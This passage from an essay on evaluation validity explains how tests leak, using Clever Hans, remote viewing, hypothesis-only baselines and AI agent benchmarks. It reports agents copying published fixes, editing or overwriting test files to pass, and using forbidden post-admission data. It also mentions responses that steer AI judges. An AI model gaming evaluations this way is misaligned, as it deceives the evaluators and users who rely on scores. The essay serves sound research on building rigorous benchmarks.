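# How capability tests leak: evaluations passed without the skill they measure

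## What does it mean for a capability test to leak?

A capability test is a way to find out whether a person, an animal or a machine has a particular skill. The tester cannot observe the skill directly, so she sets tasks, scores the responses, and infers the skill from the score. AI researchers call such tests evaluations, and call a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments use them to judge what the model can do.

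A test leaks when its set-up gives the test-taker, or whoever judges the work, information or control that can earn marks without the skill, so a good score may not show that the test-taker has it. For example, a pupil can copy from a neighbour, and a program can find the answer key in an unlocked folder. Teachers and psychologists have long dealt with this problem. It has become more pressing with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. This is because agents can often use the tools they need for the work to get the answer as well.

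### An exam question and a software repair

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for writers of medical exams, contains a question that begins "The easiest way to get an update on medical information is". The choices are books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. The right answer is the internet, which is the only choice that is singular, like the verb. A student can use that clue to pick it without knowing how doctors keep up to date.

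The *evaluation protocol* is everything that turns behaviour into a score. In an exam, that means the questions, the answer choices, whatever students may bring into the room, and the marking key. The *target capability* is the skill the score is meant to measure, here a piece of medical knowledge. A *side channel* is a path by which information or control reaches the test-taker or the judge and lets the test-taker earn the score without that skill. In this question, the grammar is a side channel because it gives away the answer. An *exposure* is a side channel that exists in a given protocol, whether or not anyone has used it. The examiner created one by printing the question, even if every student knew the answer. A student who chooses by grammar is taking a *shortcut*, which means using an exposure instead of the target capability to score.

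The same terms apply to SWE-bench Pro, a test that asks AI agents to make changes that programmers once made to real, public software. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to add a data-import feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The target capability was working out the change and writing it. The protocol allowed internet access, and the task's identifier contained the code number of the public change that had solved the problem. The agent downloaded the project's public history, found that change and copied the finished files. Evaluators often have a legitimate reason for allowing internet access. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, allowed it on a related benchmark so that agents could install the software the tasks required.

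A test can also expose its answers without the agent using them. One task in the benchmark AutoLab is to write a fast routine that matches the rows of two tables. The set-up leaves the expected number of matches and a checksum in a test folder, so a program could return those values without doing the matching. In the run Shao and colleagues examined, the agent ignored them and wrote a working routine.

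### When the skill stops being necessary

Shao and colleagues propose that a score should be read as evidence of a skill only if the protocol keeps that skill necessary for success. The condition covers every way the score could be earned, not just how one agent earned it. The table-matching run was honest, and its score may well be good evidence about that agent, but the task still fails the condition because another agent could pass by opening the folder.

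A test can leak even when its questions are good and its metric is fair. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark that puts an agent in the role of an airline's service desk. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal should leave the booking database unchanged, so the grader (the program that marks the result) compares the database before and after. But an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks, so a null agent, one that returned only empty replies, scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o.

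Zhu and colleagues set a stricter requirement than Shao and colleagues do. They call a task valid if an agent can solve it "if and only if" it has the target capability. A leak violates the "only if" part by letting agents pass without the capability, which makes scores too high. A task can also be broken, so that even agents with the capability fail it. This violates the "if" part and makes scores too low. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

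Strict necessity is too demanding a condition for a single four-option question, because a blind guess is right one time in four. The condition works better for whole scores, because the tester knows what score to expect from guessing and can check whether a system without the skill could score higher by other means.

Whether a test has leaked also depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which concerned exams and workplace assessments, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and not to the test itself. The OpenLibrary run is decent evidence that the agent can track down a published fix, but very weak evidence that it could have written one.

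### Leaks without cheating

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evaluation cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman). A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and how the evaluator has implemented it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement. A model can cheat without breaking any rules or understanding what the evaluator wanted. NIST explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement.

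The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties its definition of cheating more closely to a task's rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an unintended route, through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. An agent that reads a public fix when nobody has ruled this out might not meet AISI's definition but would still meet CAISI's. AISI, too, uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

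Both definitions start from something the model does, but a leak does not require that. Shao and colleagues found a run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks, in which the agent was asked to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading it. The submission was empty and the benchmark's own check flagged it as invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks.

A test can also leak through an honest mistake. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes a tool to test a program for flaws. The tool crashes because of its own bug, but the agent attributes the crash to the program. The grader checks only for a crash, so it credits the agent with finding a flaw.

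In other cases, a model tries to cheat but its score is still valid. CAISI saw several models edit the test files on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits did not raise their scores. An evaluator who wants to measure the skill needs to know whether the score is inflated, which is a separate question from whether the model meant to cheat.

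### What leaks, and to whom

Leaks differ in what gets through and in who receives it. The table gives a typical case for each combination.

| What leaks | To the system | To its judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | An agent finds a published fix; a student spots a cue in the wording | A judge learns the right answer before interpreting a vague response, and reads the answer into it |
| Control of the marking | An agent can rewrite the tests that mark its work | Text inside a response steers a language-model judge; a human judge picks the criterion after seeing the responses |
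| The identity of the system | A system learns which contestant it is, or recognises a copy of itself, and adapts | A judge can tell who produced a response and favours or penalises the maker |

Control of the marking is the most drastic of these, since a system that has it can pass without giving an answer. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the tests without the password, replacing each with a statement that is always true, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

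Identity works less directly, because knowing who produced an answer does not improve the answer and raises a score only if somebody reacts to it. A judge who recognises a favourite's style may mark generously. On the system's side, the closest everyday example is a patient in a drug trial who reports feeling better because she has found out that she is getting the real drug and not the placebo. The usual precaution is blinding, which keeps judges or participants from knowing facts that could bias the result.

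### What a cue is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a leak can change a score. Suppose a system has the skill to solve 30% of the questions on a four-option test, and 40% of all questions contain a usable cue, such as a grammatical slip. Cues are equally common on hard and easy questions. When the system cannot solve a question, it follows the cue if there is one and guesses if there isn't.

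Out of 1,000 questions it solves 300. Of the remaining 700, 280 carry a cue, and it gets all of these right. It guesses on the other 420 and gets 105. The total is 685, or 68.5%. With the cues removed it would guess on all 700 and get 175, for a total of 475, or 47.5%. In general, with *s* for the share it can solve, *c* for the share with a usable cue and *g* for the chance of a lucky guess:

score with cues = *s* + (1 − *s*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*]

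score without cues = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

score inflation = (1 − *s*) × *c* × (1 − *g*) = 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.21

Score inflation is the score with the shortcut available minus the score on the same tasks without it. Here it is 21 percentage points. A reader who makes the usual correction for guessing but does not know about the cues would conclude from the score of 68.5% that the system can solve 58% of the questions, nearly twice the true share.

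Weaker systems gain most from cues because they have more unsolved questions on which a cue can help. A better system that truly solves 60% would score 70% without cues and 82% with them, so its lead over the weaker one shrinks from 22.5 points to 13.5. Luo and Peng (2026) saw something similar in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* when they planted correct answers in sources that models could consult. The larger of two related models led by 5.0 points without the planted answers and trailed by 0.6 with them, though the second difference is too uncertain to show that the order reversed.

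The 21 points depend on cues being spread independently of difficulty. The score would be 77.5% if every cue were on a question the system could not solve, and 55% if the cues fell first on questions it could solve without them.

People also miss cues. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, gave 263 medical students a mock exam in two versions. Where one group got a flawed question, the other got a clean question on the same content. Making the right answer the longest raised the average on those questions from 61.9% to 66.2%. Clues from eponymous terms (medical names taken from a person) raised it from 63.0% to 71.3%. A third kind of clue, a pair of matching options that should have narrowed the choice, made no significant difference. By the formula, the 8.3-point gain from the eponym clue is roughly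 what we would expect if it had led students to the right answer on between a fifth and a quarter of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. So *c* is better read as the share of questions on which the test-taker notices and uses the cue, and it can be higher for a sharper test-taker on the same test.

### Memory, chance and narrow tests

Other faults can make a score misleading, and they call for different repairs.

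A model may have memorised a test's questions and answers from its training data. It can then answer correctly without the reasoning, just as it could if the answers leaked during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks during the test, in which an agent's web search returns traces of the benchmark, the source of a question or the answer itself. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so the model can't have memorised it. An evaluator can fix a leak in the protocol and run the same system again, but a model that has memorised the answers needs to be tested with fresh questions.

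Luo and Peng's experiment separates answers a model finds during the test from answers it remembers from training. They gave the same model the same question twice, once with a correct answer planted in a source and once with a wrong one. What the model remembered from training was the same both times, but scores were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer, so the models were using what they found during the test.

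Random error comes from the limited number of questions and from systems that respond differently on different runs. A longer test reduces this error but not the inflation from a leak. In the worked example, the standard error would be about 4.6 points with 100 questions and about 1.5 with 1,000, but the same leak would inflate the score by 21 points in both.

Finally, a test may cover too little of the skill. Messick called this construct underrepresentation and distinguished it from "construct-irrelevant easiness", in which stray clues or familiar material let some people answer correctly for the wrong reasons. A medical exam with questions only about the heart is too narrow, though nobody can pass it without knowing about hearts. Adding questions on other organs would fix that problem, but it wouldn't remove a grammatical cue if the same examiner wrote the new questions in the same way.

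A test that is too narrow can be hard to distinguish from one that leaks when the narrow part is the grading. KernelBench tests whether AI systems can write correct code for graphics chips. Its grader varied the input values but always used the same shapes and memory layouts, which Zhu and colleagues estimated overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points. If code passes but happens to fail on other shapes, the test was too narrow. But if a system learns which shapes the grader uses and writes code only for those, the gap in coverage has become an exposure and the code is a shortcut.

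## How did earlier tests of unusual abilities fail?

Psychologists were finding leaks in tests decades before there were AI systems to evaluate. Some of the best records, including one of the earliest, about a horse, come from tests of abilities that seemed too good to be true, because these attracted sceptics who wanted to know exactly how the test worked.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse called Hans that appeared to count, calculate, read and recognise musical notes. Hans answered mostly by tapping with his right forefoot. He also answered strangers, even when von Osten was away, so a secret code between Hans and von Osten seemed unlikely. That September a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses, looked for deliberate tricks and found none.

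*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that followed. Oskar Pfungst, working with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran most of the trials in October and November 1904. His main idea was to vary what the questioner knew. In one series he showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when only the horse could see the card.

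To test Hans on sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the total, he got 29 of 31 right.

Keeping the answer from the questioner was not enough if someone else nearby knew it. Pfungst asked Hans for the weekday of 14 dates and got four correct answers, which seemed slightly high for guessing. The horse's keeper was standing by and confirmed that he had known those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out either.

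These trials showed that Hans depended on somebody who knew the answer, but not how the answer reached him. So Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in only 2 of the 35 in which he did not. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round. Discomfort from the blinders could not explain the failures, because Hans did well wearing them when he could see the questioner.

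An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had given much less clear results. Hans scored 24% when he certainly could not see the questioner, but 72% in the 39 trials where Pfungst was unsure whether he could. Von Osten counted the unsure trials as ones where Hans could not see the questioner. By that count, Hans would have been right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, and the experiment would have seemed to rule out visual signals.

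The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

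Hardly any questioners knew they were making these movements. The September group had investigated whether the men who exhibited Hans were cheating, and was probably right that they weren't, but an honest questioner could still give Hans the answer without realizing it.

Von Osten had also tested his belief that Hans could hear questions that people only spoke in their heads. He tried to block the sound, for instance with ear-muffs. Hans failed 19 of the 20 trials in which von Osten thought the sound was blocked and succeeded in all 28 of the others, but von Osten knew which trials Hans was supposed to fail. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans got some of the "deaf" ones right, and he did just as well when Pfungst didn't ask the question even silently. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had produced the pattern.

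### Whose picture was typed?

Facilitated communication raised a similar problem with much more at stake. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. Many of the typists had autism and spoke little or not at all, yet some seemed to produce fluent sentences. If the facilitator knows the expected answer, however, a correct answer does not show which of the two people it came from.

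In 1993 Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested facilitated communication by asking participants to name pictures. In some trials the helper did not know what the picture was, and in others the participant typed without help. In a third set the helper and participant each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones. Participants could not name the pictures without help. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the picture the helper had seen, which showed that the helpers were unknowingly choosing the words.

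Trials in which the participant and helper see different pictures are more informative than trials in which the helper sees nothing. If a participant fails when the helper is blindfolded, a defender of the method can blame the participant's anxiety about the test or the helper's uncertainty, but neither explains why the typing would name a picture that only the helper had seen. Luo and Peng similarly used planted answers to trace the source of a response.

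Other researchers used screens, earphones and blindfolds. Some used message passing, in which the disabled person learns something while the helper is out of the room and then tries to type it when the helper returns. All these designs keep the helper from knowing the answer when the typing begins. At least ten blind studies published between 1993 and 1998 failed to find authentic communication. These results concern only the typing. A participant may still have recognised the picture, and the original sort of test, in which the helper also saw it, gave no evidence about whether they did.

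### Remote viewing and the order of the transcripts

In the tests of Hans and facilitated communication, the answer reached whoever was producing the response. In the remote-viewing experiments at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), information allegedly leaked to the judge.

The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff began these experiments in the early 1970s. One experimenter travelled to a randomly chosen place near SRI while a subject, shut in a room with another experimenter, tried to describe it. After a series of sessions, a judge visited each site and ranked the transcripts by how well they matched it. In the first series, with the subject Pat Price, the judge ranked the correct transcript first at seven of the nine sites, when chance would give about one. Puthoff and Targ put the probability of getting this result by chance at 0.0000029, according to the National Academies'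 1988 review *Paranormal Phenomena*.

Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, reported that they ran the experiment themselves and could not reproduce the result. They suspected the transcripts, which recorded everything said in each session, including remarks unrelated to the place. In one, an experimenter encouraged Price by mentioning his three previous successes, which shows that the session was the fourth.

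Knowing the order of the sessions helps a judge only if he also knows the order of the sites. Marks (1982), in *Remote Viewing Revisited*, reported that SRI had given its judge, Arthur Hastings, a list of Price's sites in the order of the visits. Puthoff denied this in a 1978 letter but conceded it in a 1980 letter, calling it an inadvertent error. A judge who knew both orders could match each transcript to its site by its position in the list.

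Marks then tested the cues alone. He gave people in New Zealand, about 12,000 km from the sites, the list and the stray remarks from the Price transcripts, but none of the descriptions. These people matched the transcripts to the sites as accurately as Hastings had.

He did the same with six transcripts from a second series, with a subject named Hella Hammid, in which he had counted 24 cues. Four of the six carried dates. One New Zealand judge used the dates and the name of the traveller to sort the transcripts into three pairs. In one session Hammid mentioned having noticed the pumpkin field on the way back, so the pumpkin patch had to belong to an earlier session. In another she recalled that the traveller had said he would see her in church. The judge matched that transcript to the church, but it came from the merry-go-round session on the same day, so the judge got those two wrong and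 the other four right. Scores were the sum of the ranks given to the correct transcripts, where 6 is perfect and guessing would give 21 on average. This judge scored 8, the two other New Zealand judges scored 8 and 10, and Hastings had scored 9.

This is very good evidence that the cues were available to Hastings, but weaker evidence that he used them, since he also had the descriptions and had visited the sites. To find out whether the descriptions were any good, somebody had to remove the cues and have the transcripts judged again.

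Marks and Kammann had tried judging five of Price's transcripts without clues to the order of the sessions, and their two judges did no better than chance. Puthoff and Targ (1979) replied in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* with a larger attempt by the psychologist Charles Tart, and *Nature* published a reply by all three in 1980. Tart took all nine Price transcripts and deleted every phrase he thought could hint at the order or refer to another session. He shuffled the transcripts and the sites separately. A new judge then visited each site and rated every transcript against it from 0 to 100. She gave the correct transcript the highest rating at seven of the nine sites, as many as the best of the earlier judges. Random matching would do that well about once in 10,000 attempts.

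Tart had chosen this judge after testing two candidates on five edited transcripts from another SRI series. He rejected one, who matched a single transcript, and kept the other, who matched all five. He argued that the task takes skill, and that Marks and Kammann's judges had probably lacked either the skill or the motivation to find a real effect. That worry is reasonable, and even a good judge cannot find a match in transcripts that contain no information. But the test would also favour a judge who was good at noticing leftover cues, so the result depends on how thoroughly Tart had edited the transcripts. The tiny probabilities rule out luck, but they don't show whether the matches came from psychic ability or cues.

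Puthoff and Targ also pointed to the descriptions themselves. Price had named Hoover Tower when it was the target, and no cue given to a judge could explain that. But the tower is a well-known local landmark, and the National Academies gave such correspondences no scientific weight because nobody can work out how likely they are by chance.

Outsiders could not check Tart's editing for years because Puthoff and Targ did not release the transcripts. Marks already doubted the editing in 1982, because he had found 24 cues in the Hammid transcripts, which Puthoff and Targ said they had checked for even the weakest possible cue. The Price transcripts became available in July 1985, and in 1986 Marks and Christopher Scott reported that Tart's edited versions still contained cues. Marks was a party to the dispute throughout, but he was right about the order of the list and the presence of cues, which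 outsiders can check. Tart's result therefore cannot count as evidence that the descriptions matched the places, though the remaining cues do not prove that his judge relied on them.

A better fix is to keep cues out of the record from the start. A team can stop the people in the room from mentioning dates or earlier sessions, and have someone with no other part in the experiment shuffle the materials. Marks listed six reports of carefully controlled experiments, including his own with Kammann, and none found an effect.

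### Changing who knows what

Experimenters exposed both kinds of leak by changing who knew what. Pfungst kept the questions the same and changed what the people around the horse knew. Wheeler and colleagues went further and gave the helper a different answer. The remote viewing sessions were already over, so the critics left the responses alone and changed what the judge received. The New Zealand judges got only the cues, while Tart meant his judge to get the descriptions with the cues removed. An evaluator can also test the blinding more directly by asking judges to guess what she has hidden from them.

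Changing what the questioner knew would not have exposed the problem in the SRI tests. The experimenter in the room with Price was supposed to know neither the target nor the list of possible sites. Even if that precaution worked, a chance remark about an earlier session could help the judge weeks later.

Before anyone had a machine to test, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A questioner exchanges messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted typed answers, ideally sent by teleprinter (a typewriter that transmits over a wire), so that tone of voice would not help the questioner. Without this precaution, a machine that conversed as well as a person would still lose if it sounded like a machine, and its score would be too low.

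Turing's other precaution was against telepathy, which he took seriously because he thought the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming. If the questioner held up playing cards and asked each contestant for their suits, a telepathic man might get 130 out of 400 right and a guessing machine about 100. The questioner could then tell them apart without learning anything about how well the machine thinks. Turing compared this to a questioner talking to himself while a contestant listens with an ear to the wall. He suggested putting the contestants in a "telepathy-proof room" to prevent it.

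The teleprinter limits what the judge learns about the contestants, while the room limits what they learn from the judge. Turing ran no trials and found both channels by considering what each party could learn outside the typed conversation. He also considered a machine that guessed card suits with a random number generator. If the judge could influence the generator by thought, the machine might guess better than chance, and the judge might no longer be able to identify it.

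## When can the answer be worked out from part of the question?

Marks gave his New Zealand judges the stray remarks from the remote-viewing transcripts but none of the descriptions. AI researchers call this method a *partial-input baseline*. They remove the part of each task that the skill depends on and measure how well a system does with the rest. For a reading test, they might remove the passage and keep the questions. If the score stays well above chance, some of the questions can be answered without the skill.

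### How a partial-input baseline works

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a partial-input baseline. A researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened examples, and scores it on the shortened test. She can also skip the training and ask a modern language model the partial questions. Prompting shows what the model can already work out, while training also picks up patterns that run through the whole dataset, which no model could know in advance.

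She then has to compare the score with chance. If some answers are more common than others, a fairer comparison is the score from always giving the most common one. In ADD-1, a dataset with two possible labels, 85% of the test examples have the same label, so a system that scores 85% may have learned nothing.

### Answers from one sentence

The best-known early results concern natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The answer depends on how the sentences relate, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

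Online workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the captions. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got 52% to 54%, compared with about 35%.

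The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so words like "nobody" and "no" were clues to the false label. For sentences that might be true, workers often added a purpose or a reason. For true ones, they made the caption vaguer, for instance by changing "dog" to "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample sentences for a caption about two dogs in a field mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Each sentence is fine by itself, but certain words appear more often with certain labels, so a person checking the examples one at a time would probably miss the pattern.

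Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a model given only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, it beat the score from always guessing the most common label. It reached 69% on SNLI and 86.6% on SPR, where the best published result from systems given both sentences was 80.6%. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses.

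On the other four datasets, the model gave the most common label every time. These were also the four smallest, with at most 10,000 pairs each, while the other six had at least 25,000, so the model may have had too few examples to learn any cues they contained. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work on one of the four, SICK, in which negation and word overlap between the two sentences predicted the labels well.

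Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur and colleagues gave language models the answer choices without the question. With only a few worked examples and no further training, the models did significantly better in 11 of 12 cases than they would have by always picking the most common answer, and larger models tended to score higher. One possible reason is that correct answers differ in style from wrong ones, as in the mock medical exam where the right answer was the longest. The paper recommends reporting the choices-only score next to the usual one.

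### Image questions without the image

Suppose a test shows a photograph of a street and asks for the colour of the sidewalk. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) points out that grey is a good guess even without the photograph. That guess relies on general knowledge about the world. A model could also rely on patterns in the test, for instance that the answer to most counting questions is "2".

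Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a text-only model gains from patterns in the test itself. They split a test's questions into five parts, trained the model on four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this with a fresh copy of the model for each part. From the resulting score, they subtracted the same model's score before training to get the gain.

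After training, the text-only model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, another vision test. Both tests use question templates, which leave strong regularities. For example, when CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, the answer was books in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and a bookcase in none of 42. Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

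A blind test, which gives a model only the text of the questions, can miss patterns that the model could learn with training. Before training, the text-only model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), whose makers had selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

Even if a real model never trains on the test's answers, it may train on questions from the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with vision and by 18.8 without. Most of the improvement may therefore have depended little on vision.

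They also tried to repair the test by removing the 54% of questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the widening depended on which questions were removed.

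*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The models often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description.

The percentage of its accuracy that a model keeps without the images somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%. If we subtract that from both scores, GPT-5.1 still kept 57% of its accuracy above chance.

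Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Unlike the radiologists, the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source, so the comparison is weak evidence of the medical skill of either. But it shows that a system could top this test without being able to process images.

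The wording of a blind test also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. They suggest that the model uses more hidden patterns in the second case, though they did not examine the mechanism directly. Either way, an evaluator who only asks models to guess is likely to underestimate the leak.

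To repair the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks. Some of the removed questions were probably fine, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of questions by luck. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, which is below chance. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered incorrectly from the text alone, and the text could mislead it in the same way when the image is present, so the low score doesn't prove that it can't use images. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

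The part of a question that is enough to answer it can be an image. *ASTERISM* (2026) reports that, across 19 benchmarks with questions about several images, a single image was enough for 21.2% of the 32,688 questions. The question alone was enough for another 3.0%. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some tests where systems look up documents using a picture and a question, they did about as well with the picture alone, because it always showed the main subject of the right document.

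### Explaining a model without looking inside it

Partial-input baselines have also exposed a problem in tests of interpretability tools, which researchers use to find out what happens inside a model. Some of these tools use a second model to describe the first model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A typical test gives the first model some text about the United States and checks whether the tool can identify the dollar as the country's currency from the activations.

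The second model may already know the answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave the second model the original text and the question, but not the first model's activations. With Llama 3 as both models, this baseline averaged 64% across six kinds of fact, the same as LIT, the better of the two tools they tested. With another model, Ministral, the baseline scored 68% and LIT scored 61%. A tool can therefore do well on these tests without revealing anything about the first model.

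Li and colleagues tested whether the tools could reveal anything more by training the first model on made-up facts about invented people. The second model had never seen these facts, so only the activations could supply them. The first model had learned the facts, but both tools scored zero on every attribute.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement and trained only the second model on the facts. A faithful tool should have found nothing, but LIT gave the "right" attributes 12% to 45% of the time. Some of those may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possible values. Still, the pattern resembles the facilitated-communication trials in which the typed word named the picture only the helper had seen. The researchers used fairly small models and mostly question-answering tasks, and they do not conclude that such tools are useless. But their results mean that a test of these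 tools needs facts that the describing model can't supply itself.

### Cues left by how the data were made

People who build a dataset often leave clues to the answer where they would not think to look. In KDD Cup 2008, a competition to detect breast cancer from X-ray data, patients' identification numbers helped predict who had cancer. This was probably because the organisers combined patients from several sources with different cancer rates, and each source had its own range of numbers.

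Some tests check whether a model notices that a question about an image has no answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one set, where the unanswerable questions were made by removing options or using standard templates, a simple classifier could separate them perfectly from the answerable ones using only the text. In another set, where parts of the images had been covered up, the classifier could do the same using only the images.

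A program that generates simulated data can leak the answer. Shao and colleagues examined a test of causal discovery, in which a system gets data on several variables and has to work out which ones cause which. This is hard because data can show that two variables are linked without showing which one causes the other. But the program listed every cause before its effects, so allowing each variable to have only earlier variables as causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes this cue. Shao and colleagues constructed the case as a probe, so it doesn't show how often agents find such a cue, but the submitted code would have looked like a normal method to anyone who did not know how the program ordered its variables.

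Variable names can also help a model work out the direction of a causal link, and whether that is a leak depends on what the test is for. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) gave language models the names of variables, and sometimes descriptions, but no data. The models got the direction right for 96% of the true links they found, compared with 77% for statistical methods working from data. Kitson and Constantinou treat what the models infer from names as useful background knowledge, which it often would be in practice, but in a test of inference from data alone it would be a leak. The descriptions may also have helped the models a little, because the model that wrote them had been given the correct causal network.

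In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build models that predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The finished medical record also contains information that nobody has at admission, such as the length of the stay, later procedures and complications. In the hospital results that Bao and colleagues used to calibrate their simulated data, including this information raised the AUPRC, a measure of how well a model picks out rare cases, from 0.242 to 0.444. A doctor using the model at admission would get none of this improvement.

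In runs from September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used information from after admission in 10 of 10 attempts when they had no rule against it, and in none of 10 when the instructions limited them to what is known at admission. The rule had worked less well with other models in August, when DeepSeek-chat broke it in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. A Claude model did not use the later information with or without the rule, but Bao and colleagues tested it only in a chat.

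A simple procedure that adds whichever variable most improves the score also selected variables with information from after the time of prediction, so the problem is not limited to language models. Renaming these variables did not stop the agents from picking them, and a filter that looked for suspicious names failed. The method that worked traced each variable to its sources and rejected it if any source came after the time of prediction or if the agent had not declared its sources.

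### When the bug report names the file

A cue in a benchmark may also be common in the real work that the benchmark imitates. SWE-bench Verified consists of reports of software problems, called issues, that programmers have since fixed. Earlier researchers tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing from the issue alone, because a model that does this unusually well on benchmark issues may have memorised them. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, first checked whether the issues revealed which file needed fixing.

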